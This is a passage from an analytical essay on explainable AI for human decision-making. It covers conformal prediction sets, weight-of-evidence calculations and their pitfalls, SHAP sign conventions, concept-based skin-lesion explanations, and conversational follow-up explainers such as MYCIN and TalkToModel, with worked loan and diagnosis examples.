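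Buçinca and colleagues found that the more people trusted and liked a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. In those cases, cognitive forcing, which prompts extra thinking, significantly improved the full decision of which ingredient to remove and what to replace it with, but only for people who enjoy mental effort. Gajos and Mamykina found that such people also learned more from explanations without recommendations.

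Miller expects evaluative AI to run into the same trouble. He concedes that it will probably not reduce mental effort and that people may ignore the evidence, and he predicts that participants in future experiments will opt for less work and get worse results. He thinks designers may have to accept this if they want better decisions. He also points out that studies of how little people engage with explanations mostly used members of the public making low-stakes choices, and that experts with more to lose might behave differently. The point is fair, but it applies equally to the two nutrition studies, which are among the main experiments he cites against recommendations.

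He limits the proposal's scope, which makes it easier to defend, and he accepts that Bluster can be useful when time is short or the stakes are low. A doctor diagnosing one suspicious lesion is making the kind of infrequent, serious decision he has in mind. A loan officer with forty files mostly isn't making such decisions, though she might use his approach for the few applications that come out close to 50%.

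## How evidence for and against each hypothesis is calculated

Miller describes what a doctor should see on the screen and leaves the calculations to existing methods. Software built on his framework has to choose which diagnoses to show and calculate how strongly each finding counts for or against each one. The results depend heavily on the method, since the same finding can count for a diagnosis under one reasonable method and against it under another.

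### Choosing the options

The simplest rule is a cut-off, such as showing every diagnosis with a probability above 20%, or every one within Miller's margin of the most likely. But the software's probabilities may be wrong. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, note that the numbers a modern neural network gives for each option can't be taken at face value as probabilities, so a 20% cut-off doesn't tell the doctor how often the right diagnosis will make the list. Always showing the top three instead makes easy and hard cases look the same.

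Conformal prediction uses past cases to set the cut-off, so that the list contains the right answer with a chosen frequency. The result is a prediction set. Suppose a clinic accepts that the list will miss the right diagnosis 10% of the time, and has 99 past lesions with confirmed diagnoses that it did not use to train the classifier. The procedure is:

1. For each past lesion, subtract the probability that the classifier gave to the correct diagnosis from 1. A high score means a bad miss.
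2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Say it is 0.82.
3. For a new lesion, list every diagnosis whose own score is below 0.82, which means a probability above 18%.

The list therefore grows when the classifier spreads its probability over several diagnoses, and shrinks to one when it strongly favours a single diagnosis.

The coverage guarantee, for an accepted error rate α, is:

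P(the correct diagnosis is on the list) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds because the new lesion's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to the other 99, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This is true for any classifier, though a bad one produces longer lists. The guarantee assumes only that the new lesion and the old ones are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. This assumption fails if the clinic starts seeing a different kind of patient.

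The guarantee also holds only on average. Suppose 90% of the lesions are naevi (ordinary moles) and 10% are melanomas. If the list includes the right answer for 94% of the naevi and 54% of the melanomas, overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.54 = 90%, which meets the guarantee, but the list misses 46% of the melanomas. Cresswell and colleagues warn that coverage may not hold within subgroups, including the difficult cases that get long lists.

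The list also doesn't account for how bad each mistake would be. If missing a melanoma is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, a biopsy is worthwhile whenever the probability of melanoma is above 1/21, or about 5%. The clinic's rule drops everything at 18% or below, so it would leave out a melanoma with a probability of 10% even though the doctor should test for it.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) contrasts prediction sets with calibrated probabilities, which match how often things happen, and finds that the best way to use a set is not fully defined. A doctor who sees only the set "melanoma or naevus" can't tell whether the odds are even or four to one, so calibrated probabilities would be more useful for a choice that depends on those odds.

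### Prediction sets in the hands of people

Cresswell and colleagues tested the lists on 450 people recruited online, 50 for each combination of three tasks and three conditions. Participants named objects in photographs that appeared for 0.22 seconds, picked the emotion in Reddit comments, or decided what type of thing a name in a sentence referred to. They worked alone, with the AI's top three answers, or with a conformal list. The researchers matched the two kinds of list on how often they contained the right answer, but the conformal lists were shorter on average and grew longer when the AI was unsure.

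| Task | AI's top answer correct | Average length of conformal list | Gain in accuracy over a top-three list | Did people with conformal lists beat the AI's top answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 2.49 | 0.4 | No |
| Names | 91.1% | 1.82 | 0.7 | No |

(The gain is in standard deviations, so 0.5 means half of the typical spread between participants.)

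The gains over both top-three lists and no help were statistically significant on all three tasks. On the emotions task, people got 59.1% right with conformal lists and 55.4% with top-three lists, but they would have done better by accepting the AI's top answer every time. Only the object task met Fok and Weld's standard of complementary performance. The lists made people reliably faster only on the names task. For objects that the AI often got wrong, such as bandages and batteries, people tended to do worse with the AI's help than alone.

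This is decent evidence for letting list length vary, but weaker evidence for withholding recommendations, because the lists helped most when they contained a single answer, which amounts to a recommendation. With slightly longer emotion lists, averaging 2.77 options, accuracy fell to 56.9%, mainly because fewer lists had only one option.

The experiment also had no group that saw only the AI's top answer. Babbar and colleagues made that comparison in 2022, but Cresswell and colleagues object that Babbar's team hand-picked the images, which invalidates the coverage guarantee. Participants in the newer experiment also saw the right answer after every question, so they could learn how far to trust the lists. They chose from the list 92% to 99% of the time, very close to its stated coverage. A doctor who waits weeks for a biopsy result, or a loan officer who waits years for a default, gets much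 less practice in judging how far to trust such lists.

### Weight of evidence

Once the hypotheses are chosen, the software has to weigh the findings for and against each one. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) proposed using the weight of evidence for this. They trace the idea to Charles Peirce in 1878, and the statistician I. J. Good later popularised it.

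It comes straight from Bayes' rule. Write h for a hypothesis, such as "the patient has flu", and x for a finding, such as a fever. P(x | h) is the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the hypothesis after the finding:

P(h | x) = P(x | h) × P(h) / P(x)

The same rule holds for "not h". Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(x), and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

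log [P(h | x) / P(not h | x)] = log [P(h) / P(not h)] + log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

The left side is the log-odds of the hypothesis after seeing the finding, and the first term on the right is the log-odds before. The last term is the weight of evidence, woe(h | x), which is positive when the finding supports the hypothesis and negative when it counts against it. If a fever is twice as common in people with flu as in people without it, its weight is log 2, or 0.69 in natural logarithms, and seeing a fever doubles the odds of flu.

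Good showed that this is the only measure, apart from a constant multiplier, that depends on nothing but the two likelihoods, is all anyone needs to update a prior probability, and adds up across separate pieces of evidence.

The weight also separates the finding from the base rate, the probability of the disease before anyone looks at the patient. People tend to neglect base rates, and Alvarez-Melis and colleagues hoped that showing them separately would help. In their study of ten machine learning practitioners, seven struggled with base rates during the tutorial, and most ignored them or used them incorrectly. They were still able to answer later questions where base rates mattered, perhaps because the tool also displayed the final probabilities. Some participants also confused a negative weight with a negative input value, and two gave wrong answers as a result.

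### Words for strength, and weights for importance

Few people can interpret a weight of 1.4, so Alvarez-Melis and colleagues gave their participants a verbal scale:

| Label | Likelihood ratio | Weight, for or against |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | Over 100 | Over 4.61 |
| Strong | Between 10 and 100 | Between 2.3 and 4.61 |
| Substantial | Between 3 and 10 | Between 1.15 and 2.3 |
| Not worth mentioning | Under 3 | Under 1.15 |

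The cut-offs are in natural logarithms, although the same tutorial gives log 2 as 0.30, which is the base-10 value. A ratio of 100 is 4.61 in natural logarithms but 2 in base 10, so applying the cut-offs to the base-10 value would wrongly class the evidence as "substantial".

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to evaluative AI. It let the person pick any hypothesis and see the weights for it, whereas Alvarez-Melis and colleagues had used the method to explain the model's own prediction. It kept the verbal scale, which has three grades of evidence for a hypothesis, three against and one in the middle.

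The labels are useful but can mislead. If a disease is rare, it may still be unlikely after "decisive" evidence. A ratio of 100 raises a probability of 1 in 1,000 to only about 9%. Small weights can also add up. The five contributions in the loan case are also in log-odds, and none is larger than 1.0, so the scale would label them all "not worth mentioning", including the postcode that reversed the decision. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest showing only the largest weights when there are many, which would bring back the problem of selective explanation.

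Le and colleagues also proposed multiplying each weight by an importance γ (gamma), set by someone who knows the field:

total = γ₁ × woe(h | x₁) + γ₂ × woe(h | x₂) + …

The paper's example is a skin image in which dense hair has a high weight. A doctor knows that hair is irrelevant, so in effect she sets its γ to 0. A loan officer who did the same with the postcode would change the applicant's total from −0.5 to +0.2. This is useful because it lets her apply knowledge the model lacks, but the new total reflects her judgement and is no longer faithful to what the bank's model computed. A screen that offers these adjustments should keep showing the original total.

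### A case where the sum has the wrong sign

In an invented example, a patient's lesion is bleeding and asymmetric. Three diagnoses are equally likely before these findings are considered. Within each diagnosis, the two findings are independent, so the chance of seeing both is the product of their separate chances.

| Finding | Carcinoma | Melanoma | Naevus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
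| Asymmetry | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

To weigh the evidence for basal cell carcinoma, the software needs the chance of each finding if the lesion is something else. Melanoma and naevus are equally likely, so this is the average of the two. For bleeding it is 0.2 and for asymmetry 0.55:

woe(carcinoma | bleeding) = ln(0.6 / 0.2) = +1.10

woe(carcinoma | asymmetry) = ln(0.2 / 0.55) = −1.01

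The weights sum to +0.09, so the findings together seem to count very slightly for carcinoma. The exact calculation uses the chance of seeing both findings. If the lesion is not carcinoma, that is the average of 0.24 and 0.03, which is 0.135:

woe(carcinoma | both) = ln(0.12 / 0.135) = −0.12

The findings count slightly against carcinoma. They lower its true probability from 33% to 31%, but summing the weights gives 35%.

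The sign changes because "not carcinoma" is a mixture of two diseases. Melanomas are more likely than naevi to bleed and to be asymmetric. A bleeding lesion in the mixture has a 75% chance of being a melanoma, which raises the probability of asymmetry from 55% to 67.5%. The two findings are therefore correlated within the mixture, even though they are independent within each disease. Multiplying the average probabilities of the two findings gives 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11, but the true probability of both is 0.2 × 0.675 = 0.135. This understates how well the alternatives to carcinoma explain the findings.

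The error here is small, and melanoma comes out ahead either way, but in other cases the error can change which diagnosis is chosen. Le and colleagues add up separate weights against "all other hypotheses", and they suggest that software can choose the hypothesis with the highest total when all of them start out equally likely. Suppose one finding has likelihoods of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 under diagnoses A, B and C, and another has 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The summed weights are +0.47 for A and +0.29 for B, but the true probabilities are 42% for A and 47% for B. A doctor who added up the weights would choose the less likely diagnosis, even though each weight is correct for its own finding.

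Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give a correct general formula, which calculates each weight given the findings already counted, so the total is always exact. In the carcinoma case, bleeding is counted first and keeps its weight of +1.10. Asymmetry, given bleeding, then has a weight of ln(0.2 / 0.675) = −1.22, which gives the correct total of −0.12.

The drawback is that the weights now depend on the order in which the software counts the features. If asymmetry comes first, it is worth −1.01 and bleeding +0.89. On the verbal scale, asymmetry goes from "not worth mentioning" to "substantial" just because the software counted it second. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues acknowledge that order can matter and suggest following any known structure in the data, sorting by size or choosing at random.

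When the conditional likelihoods are too hard to estimate, they use naive Bayes, which treats the findings as independent and so reduces to the simple sum. They tested how accurately their method estimates weights from limited data, using a naive Bayes classifier as both the model and the estimator. They acknowledge that this test does not measure the error from assuming independence. They do not discuss how findings that are independent within each class can be dependent within a group of classes.

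A simple way around the problem is to compare diagnoses in pairs. Comparing carcinoma with melanoma gives ln(0.6 / 0.3) = +0.69 for bleeding and ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39 for asymmetry. These add up to −0.69, which is exactly ln(0.12 / 0.24). The order of the findings doesn't matter either, because no mixture is involved. Seven diagnoses make 21 pairs, which is too many to read, but a doctor deciding between two diagnoses needs only one pair, and Miller's prototype already lets her ask for it.

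Alvarez-Melis and colleagues handle long lists of hypotheses by ruling out groups in steps, for example by explaining first why a disease is viral rather than bacterial, then why it is flu rather than another virus. Seven of their ten participants correctly answered questions that required these steps. But the early steps still compare mixtures of hypotheses, and every step keeps the model's prediction in the group that remains, so the sequence as a whole is an argument for that prediction.

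Comparing hypotheses in pairs also solves a problem with base rates. The chance of a finding without carcinoma depends on how common each of the other diseases is. If naevi were nine times as common as melanomas, the chance of bleeding without carcinoma would be 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.12, and the weight of bleeding would rise from +1.10 to +1.61. The exact weight of both findings would go from −0.12 to +0.86, so the same findings in the same patient would clearly favour carcinoma over the rest. Weight of evidence therefore fully separates findings from base rates only when each side of the comparison is a single hypothesis.

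### Sorting SHAP values into pros and cons

A designer who already has a classifier could skip these likelihoods and sort the classifier's SHAP values into positive and negative columns. For the loan applicant, this puts income and credit history in favour of lending, and debt, tenure and postcode against. The columns match the bank's model exactly, because the model is additive.

SHAP divides up the model's output, though, while weight of evidence measures how likely the inputs are under each hypothesis. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues show that the approaches can coincide for simple models, but even then the results depend on the baseline. In the simplest reading of a logistic regression, which assumes that the features don't interact and that the model's constant term is just the base rate, the weight of evidence for an input is its coefficient times its value. SHAP subtracts the input's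 average value before multiplying. Suppose, as before, that the coefficient on the debt ratio is −3 and the average ratio is 0.2. An applicant with a ratio of 0.1 has a SHAP value of −3 × (0.1 − 0.2) = +0.3, so her low debt goes in the "for" column. Her weight of evidence is −3 × 0.1 = −0.3, so the same debt goes in the "against" column. Both are correct, because SHAP compares her with an average applicant and weight of evidence compares her with someone who has no debt.

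In many classifiers with three or more options, whether a feature is shown as evidence for or against an option can also be arbitrary, because the classifier converts raw scores into probabilities using only the differences between the scores. For example, asymmetry might change the scores for carcinoma, melanoma and naevus by −1, +1 and 0, compared with a symmetric lesion. In a second, otherwise identical model, it changes them by +1, +3 and +2. Both models give the same probabilities for every patient, but asymmetry counts against carcinoma in one display and for it in the other. The gap between carcinoma and melanoma is −2 in both, so comparing pairs works here too. Designers can also calculate SHAP values on the probabilities, but then the contributions no longer add up in log-odds.

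### Evidence from images

These calculations assume inputs that a person can name. A skin image consists of pixels, and a list of influential pixels is of little use as evidence. In *Visual Evaluative AI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built a tool that turns the image into concepts and then weighs them. In their demonstration app, a user uploads an image of a lesion and picks one of seven diagnoses. For each concept, the app marks it on the image, shows five training images with the same feature, and gives the concept's weight for or against the chosen diagnosis.

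One of two methods extracts the concepts from a neural network trained on skin images. An unsupervised method called ICE finds recurring patterns in the network's internal activity and numbers them, so the user sees "Feature 1" to "Feature 8" and must infer their meaning from the examples. A supervised method called PCBM uses 12 named concepts, such as irregular streaks and blue-whitish veil. The main image collection had no labels for these concepts, so Le and colleagues learned each one from 50 positive and 50 negative examples in another dataset.

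In both versions, a weight-of-evidence model replaces the last layer of the classifier. The evidence on the screen is therefore what produces the new classifier's answer, which is an advantage over explanations added afterwards. But it describes the new classifier, and the original network may have relied on something else. Le and colleagues compared the two by F1 score, a measure out of 100 that combines how many of a model's detections are correct with how many cases it finds:

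| Network | Original | Numbered concepts with weight of evidence | Named concepts with weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.1 | 75.8 | 73.1 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 80.3 | 80.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 74.1 |

These are averages over 20 random seeds, with standard deviations of roughly five to eight points, on a test set of only 140 images. The loss in accuracy looks small, but the named concepts, which a doctor would surely prefer, did worse than the original every time. Seven numbered concepts were enough to match ResNeXt-50, whose final layer uses 2,048 features. This is encouraging because the evidence from so few concepts could fit on a screen.

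Le and colleagues read too much into the similar scores when they take them as a sign that the evidence is accurate. A classifier can reach the right diagnosis for bad reasons, and two models with similar average scores may disagree on individual patients. The named concepts also include opposites, such as regular and irregular pigmentation. A naive Bayes method counts these as separate findings, so it may count much the same observation twice. Since the training set had 1,000 images of each diagnosis, the weights presumably compare each disease with an equal mix of the other six, which no clinic would see. Le and colleagues did not test the tool on users and left experts' opinions of it to future work.

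### Evidence about the model and evidence about the patient

When a model does not supply likelihoods of its own, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues estimate them from its predictions and deliberately ignore the true labels. For example, their weight for bleeding compares lesions that the model calls carcinoma with lesions that it calls something else, whatever the biopsies found. A doctor who reads that bleeding is evidence for carcinoma will probably take it as a medical fact, but it may only describe how the model classifies lesions.

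A feature's weight as evidence about the model's output can differ completely from its weight as evidence about the patient. Suppose dense hair appears in 40% of the lesions that a model calls melanoma and 10% of the rest. Its weight is then ln(0.4 / 0.1) = +1.39, or "substantial" evidence for melanoma. If hair appears in 20% of confirmed melanomas and 20% of other lesions, its weight as evidence about the patient is zero. The +1.39 describes the model accurately and would be very useful to an engineer looking for faults. But it would mislead a doctor who added it to her own reasons for suspecting melanoma, unless the screen made clear that it describes the model's behavior.

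A naive Bayes classifier narrows this gap because it learns its likelihoods from labelled cases and uses the same numbers to make predictions. Le and colleagues used one in their housing experiment, but for one house every piece of evidence supported a medium price when the correct answer was high. All the participants who explained their choices relied on that evidence and answered incorrectly.

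The loan table has the same ambiguity. The −0.7 for the postcode describes the bank's model, which is what the applicant or a regulator needs to know about. An officer who wants to predict whether the applicant will repay instead needs to know how much more often people from that postcode have defaulted than similar people elsewhere.

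## The case for letting people ask follow-up questions

The other alternative is to keep the first answer short and let people ask for the rest, whereas evaluative AI shows more evidence from the start. The argument is that a two-line explanation that omits the loan applicant's postcode does her no harm if she can find out about it by asking, and nobody has to read more than they want to. In *Mediators*, Feldhus, Ravichandran and Möller (2022) make the case in terms of mental effort, arguing that people can take in only a few pieces of information at once, so each answer should be small and people should be able to keep asking until they have what they need.

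Dialogue also means the designer doesn't have to guess the foil, because the applicant can say which comparison she meant. Mathur and Desai (2026) go further in *Explanations as Dialogues*, arguing that the conversation around an explanation is part of what makes it work. They support this with illustrative scenarios rather than an experiment.

### WHY, HOW and the failed first answer

The idea goes back to expert systems, programs that reasoned with rules taken from human specialists. MYCIN, which advised doctors on bacterial infections in the 1970s, worked backwards from a possible conclusion, searching for rules that could establish it and prompting the doctor for any missing facts. The doctor could type WHY to find out why the program needed a fact, or HOW to find out how it had reached a conclusion. Gilbert, reviewing explanation in expert systems, notes that both answers were easy by-products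 of this reasoning. The program could answer WHY from its list of unfinished goals and HOW from its record of completed steps.

If MYCIN asked whether a bacterium grew without oxygen, the doctor could enter WHY to see the rule that used this fact to identify the bacterium. A second WHY would show why the program needed the identification, and the doctor could repeat the command until it showed the main goal of the consultation. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues expected experts and nonexperts to accept a program more readily if it could explain itself like this.

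The answers were faithful because they came from the program's record of its reasoning, but they could only cover what the program contained. MYCIN's rules linked findings to diseases but left out the medical knowledge that explained the links. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that only this knowledge can justify the rules. A doctor could therefore find out which rule the program had used but not why the rule was true. The developers of GUIDON, a tutoring program built on MYCIN, were surprised by how little its explanations helped students.

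Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, objected instead that expert systems of the time could not clarify an explanation that someone had misunderstood or answer a follow-up question in context. They treated follow-ups as feedback, and often as a sign that the first answer had failed. Their system recorded the aim of each explanation, the plan behind it and any assumptions it had made, so that it could interpret the next question and elaborate on what it had already said. A loan explainer built this way could infer that "Why?", straight after a sentence about debt, probably means "Why does my debt matter?" and not "Why did you refuse me?"

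### Seven ways to drill down

Weld and Bansal brought the idea to machine learning. They ask how anyone can trust that a simplified explanation of a complicated model includes the important details. They propose letting users "drill down until they are satisfied", and they list seven kinds of follow-up question. The loan questions here are invented.

| Follow-up | Example from the loan case | Would it bring out the postcode? |
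|---|---|---|
| Change the foil | "Why did my colleague across town get a loan?" | Yes, if the colleague matches her in everything else |
| Ask for more detail | "What else counted against me?" | Yes |
| Ask for the rationale | "Which past loans influenced this?" | Perhaps, if she notices where the borrowers lived |
| Test the sensitivity | "What is the smallest change that would get me the loan?" | Only if the answer considers postcodes |
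| Change the vocabulary | "Can you include where I live in the explanation?" | Yes, but she must already suspect it |
| Change the input | "What if I had paid off my car?" | Only if she thinks of changing the postcode |
| Adjust the model | "Retrain it without job tenure" (from the bank's staff) | No |

Most of these follow-up questions are better for checking a suspicion than for forming one. In Weld and Bansal's example, a classifier correctly labels a picture as a fish, but the user worries that the explanation points to the background more than to the fish. She asks for the training images that most influenced the answer and finds sea anemones in them, but also clownfish. She then removes the background from her picture and runs the classifier again. Her suspicion came from the first explanation, which showed her the background, whereas the two-line loan explanation gives the applicant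 no such clue.

Feldhus and colleagues add another follow-up, requesting the same explanation from a different method. This could reveal disagreements between attribution methods that a single ranking hides, but they intend it for developers, and few loan applicants would know that more than one method exists.

Suppose the applicant does ask the explainer, "What else counted against me?" She learns that her postcode did, almost as much as her job tenure. She asks whether she would have got the loan if her postcode hadn't counted, and learns that she would. She asks what counted in her favour and hears about her income and credit history. After three questions, she knows about the missing factor and knows that her application was close.

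She then asks why her postcode should count at all. The explainer can't answer, for much the same reason that MYCIN couldn't justify its rules. The bank's model contains a number for her postcode but no reason for that number, so she needs to ask someone at the bank.

The dialogue went well because she asked the right question. If she had asked "Why did you refuse me?", she might only have heard the first two reasons again. "Was it my income?" would have gotten a truthful no, and "What can I do about it?" would probably have led to advice about debt.

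### What practitioners say they want

The main evidence that people want to ask follow-up questions comes from *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues, 2022), which is based on half-hour interviews with 26 people. Fourteen were doctors who also did research, and twelve were policy researchers studying models of financial decisions such as loan approvals. All already used attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP.

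They liked seeing which features pushed a prediction up or down, but 25 disliked being unable to hold a conversation with the explanation, and 24 disliked being unable to follow up on it. Twenty-four brought up dialogue before the interviewers asked about it. Many imagined treating the model as a colleague whom they could ask to account for a decision. (Slack and colleagues went on to build a system of this kind, TalkToModel.)

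This is good evidence that specialists find their current tools frustrating. It is weaker evidence for dialogue itself, because the interviewees were describing a hope, and in other explanation studies people's preferences have poorly predicted what helps them. Part of the appeal was convenience, since 24 interviewees wanted dialogue to save them from learning and writing commands. The same number wanted the system to tell them how accurate each explanation was. One interviewee worried constantly about using an incorrect explanation, and dialogue would not fix that unless its answers were reliable.

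Unlike the loan applicant, the interviewees routinely looked at the top five to eight features behind a prediction. Any of them would have seen all five contributions in the loan case, including postcode, before asking anything.

### What people ask when they are free to ask

In *What Would You Ask the Machine Learning Model?*, Kuźba and Biecek (2020) built a chatbot around a model that predicts whether a passenger would have survived the sinking of the Titanic, and recorded what people typed. Users could enter their own details or take the part of a film character, and could then ask anything, including questions the chatbot couldn't answer. Most users came from the data science community. After removing irrelevant conversations and those with fewer than three queries, they had 621 conversations from a two-week period, containing 5,675 queries, with a median of seven per conversation.

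| Type of question | Conversations that included it |
|---|---|
| Why? | 73 |
| What if? | 72 |
| What do you know about me? | 57 |
| Questions about the data | 54 |
| Which features matter? | 31 |
| How can I improve my chances? | 24 |
| Which group does better? | 22 |
| Who is most likely to survive? | 20 |
| Questions about the model, such as its accuracy | 14 |
| Why do two passengers get different predictions? | 1 |

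Kuźba and Biecek told users to explore the model and its explanations, but only 12% of conversations included a "why" question. The counts for the question types add up to 368, so at least 253 conversations (41%) included none of them. Many users seem to have entered some details, looked at the prediction and perhaps tried again with different details.

Users made only one explicit request to explain a difference between two passengers, but they often compared passengers indirectly, by asking "What about Jack?" or by running the model on several passengers themselves. The lack of explicit requests is therefore weak evidence against Miller's claim that "why" questions are nearly always contrastive. A system that responded only to explicitly contrastive questions would miss most of these comparisons.

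Some users asked about sensitive characteristics that the model did not use, such as race, nationality and income. This supports the case for follow-ups more directly, because these users evidently had their own suspicions about what might affect the model's output. However, Kuźba and Biecek do not report how many users did this, and people may be less likely to think of a postcode than of race.

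Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, collected questions from people without a background in explainable AI. Forty participants from business, engineering, humanities and science each saw an explanation of an image classifier's output and discussed it with one of two chatbots. They asked 358 questions, about nine each:

- 168 (47%) were about the explanation in front of them, such as what its colours meant or how the method worked.
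- 103 (29%) went beyond it, for example by asking about other images or the method's limitations.
- 87 (24%) were about basic concepts, such as what a deep learning model is.

Almost three-quarters of the questions were therefore about understanding the explanation or the terms around it. This fits Moore and Swartout's view of follow-ups as repairs to an answer that didn't work. Zhang and colleagues did not separately categorize questions about what an explanation left out, so we can't tell from their counts how often anyone asked one. Because talking to the chatbot was the task, the figure of nine questions each is weak evidence of how many a busy officer or a disappointed applicant would ask.

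### The unasked question

The applicant can ask about her postcode only if she suspects that the explanation is incomplete. But a short explanation tends to seem complete, so she is less likely to ask about the postcode when the explanation leaves it out, which is when she needs to ask.

Weld and Bansal's stopping rule has the same weakness. People ask follow-up questions until they are satisfied, but a plausible answer can satisfy someone who has missed the decisive fact. The applicant who accepts "debt and job tenure" asks no questions, and the bank could still truthfully claim that the full explanation was available.

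An interface can make this worse. *Pointing* (Moore and Swartout, 1990) proposed letting users point to the part of an explanation they wanted to ask about, so the software doesn't have to work out what a vague question refers to. This is a sensible way to clear up a confusing sentence, but users can't point to a factor that isn't on the screen.

Doubts about whether people use explanation facilities are also old. *Explanation facilities and interactive systems*, a paper from the expert-system era, describes them as generally under-used, though this is an impression rather than a count.

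A defender of follow-ups could reply that not everyone has to ask. If the bank's model treats a postcode unfairly, one persistent applicant or journalist could discover it and complain on behalf of the rest. This is an advantage over a system that can't answer questions, but the process is slow and depends on someone recognising a pattern from a single case. It also doesn't help an applicant whose problem is unique to her, such as an old address the bank hasn't updated.

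### Volunteering the missing factor

The obvious remedy is for the system to disclose the omitted factor without being asked. For example, the bank could list every factor whose removal alone would reverse the decision. The applicant's total is −0.5, so the first explanation would have to include any contribution of −0.5 or lower, including her postcode.

The rule misses some cases. If two omitted factors contributed −0.3 each, removing either one would leave −0.2 and a refusal, but removing both would give +0.1 and a loan. If the total were −2, there might be no single factor that could reverse the decision, and a bank following the rule would volunteer nothing. The bank could add a short line such as "Three other factors affected this decision", so that the applicant at least knows there is something to ask about.

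Suggested questions are a lighter remedy. With a button marked "What else counted against me?", the applicant doesn't have to think of the question, though she still has to click it. But the bank would choose the buttons, and it could offer "How can I improve my chances?", which would look just as helpful while drawing her attention away from the postcode.

The Titanic chatbot provides weak evidence that buttons prompt people to ask the questions they suggest. Its only suggested question, "What do you know about me?", was the third most common. There was no version without the button, so people may have asked it just as often anyway. The question would suit the loan case well because a complete answer would list the postcode among the bank's facts about her, though it would not show how much weight the postcode carried.

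Wijekoon, Corsar and colleagues (2024), in *Tell me more*, came closer to a test. They asked 54 people to play loan applicants and question a chatbot about an AI system's decision. Everyone could choose from preset questions on three topics. After each explanation, the chatbot also offered 29 of them follow-ups, which always included written notes on the explanation. These 29 people spent an average of about 18 minutes on the task, compared with about 13 for the others, and gave more favourable ratings. One praised the suggested questions for helping to decide what to do next.

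The notes may explain much of this, because people in the other group complained that their explanations were too technical and asked for more text. The sample was also skewed towards patient people, because 19 of the 90 who started did not finish and Wijekoon and colleagues rejected another 16 for rushing.

Follow-ups also seem to have narrowed what people looked at. At least ten of the 29 people who had them explored only two of the three topics, compared with two of the 25 without them. Wijekoon and colleagues take this as a sign that the follow-ups met people's needs. It could equally mean that people who learn more about one topic feel satisfied and stop before reaching another, as an applicant might after a thorough discussion of her debt.

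Since both groups had preset questions, the experiment can't show what suggesting a question adds. Wijekoon and colleagues also didn't measure whether anyone discovered an omitted factor. The loan case would make a straightforward test. Researchers could give some refused applicants an empty question box, give others suggested questions, and tell the rest about the postcode outright, then ask all of them what decided the outcome.

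## How a conversational explainer answers, and whether its answers are true to the model

An applicant who thinks to ask about her postcode still needs a true answer. To give her one, a conversational explainer has to interpret her question, calculate something about the bank's model and put the result into words. Any of these steps can go wrong, and the reply may look just as confident when one does.

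### One question through TalkToModel

TalkToModel is an early conversational explainer that developers still use for comparison. It works with any classifier whose data fit in a table. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, show it answering questions about a model that predicts diabetes. One user asks how important body mass index (BMI) is for the predictions about patients over 30. The system answers in five steps:

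1. A language model called T5 translates the question into a command in a small formal language with 24 operations. This command amounts to "keep the patients older than 30, then find the importance rank of BMI".
2. T5 writes the command one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the language's rules to zero. Slack and colleagues call this guided decoding. The permitted feature names come from the dataset, so T5 can't write a command about a column that doesn't exist.
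3. Ordinary software runs the command. It selects the patients and calculates feature attributions for each of them.
4. The software tries several attribution methods and keeps the one with the best score for fidelity.
5. It inserts the result into a prewritten template. The user reads that BMI has an average rank of 2.86 among eight features, where 1 is the most important.

The user then asks which two features matter more than BMI "for these people". One of the 24 operations retrieves the last filter, so the new command still applies to patients over 30. The answer is glucose and a family history score.

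To train T5 for a new dataset, the software fills in handwritten question templates with that dataset's feature names and values, which usually produces 20,000 to 40,000 examples. Guided decoding ensures that every command T5 writes will run, but not that it matches the question. If an applicant asks about her neighbourhood and T5 writes a command about her income, she gets a fluent and correct answer about her income instead.

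### Four sources of error

Suppose the applicant asks, "How did my postcode affect the decision?" The true answer is that it contributed −0.7, and that without it the bank would have lent to her. Four kinds of error could spoil the reply:

| Source of error | What she might read | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Misread question | "Your income raised your chances." | Compare the command with one that a person wrote for the same question |
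| Unfaithful explanation method | "It hardly mattered," because the method returned −0.1 | Change the input and see whether the model's output moves as the explanation implies |
| Wrong wording | "It helped you," although the method returned −0.7 | Extract the claims from the reply and compare them with the calculated values |
| Omission | "It counted against you," with nothing about the reversal | Check the reply against a list of what it should contain |

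Passing one of these checks is not evidence of passing the other three. For example, a reply can report a calculation correctly even when the calculation misdescribes the model.

### How often systems misread the question

To test the parsing, Slack and colleagues wrote 50 pairs of questions and commands for each of three datasets. Online workers reworded each question eight times, and after removing poor rewordings the researchers had 536 in total. They counted a command as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. The best model, the largest version of T5 they tried, got these scores:

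| Dataset | All questions | Familiar command structures | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 63.5% | 74.6% | 44.6% |
| Reoffending | 66.4% | 76.9% | 24.1% |
| Diabetes | 76.8% | 84.4% | 51.2% |

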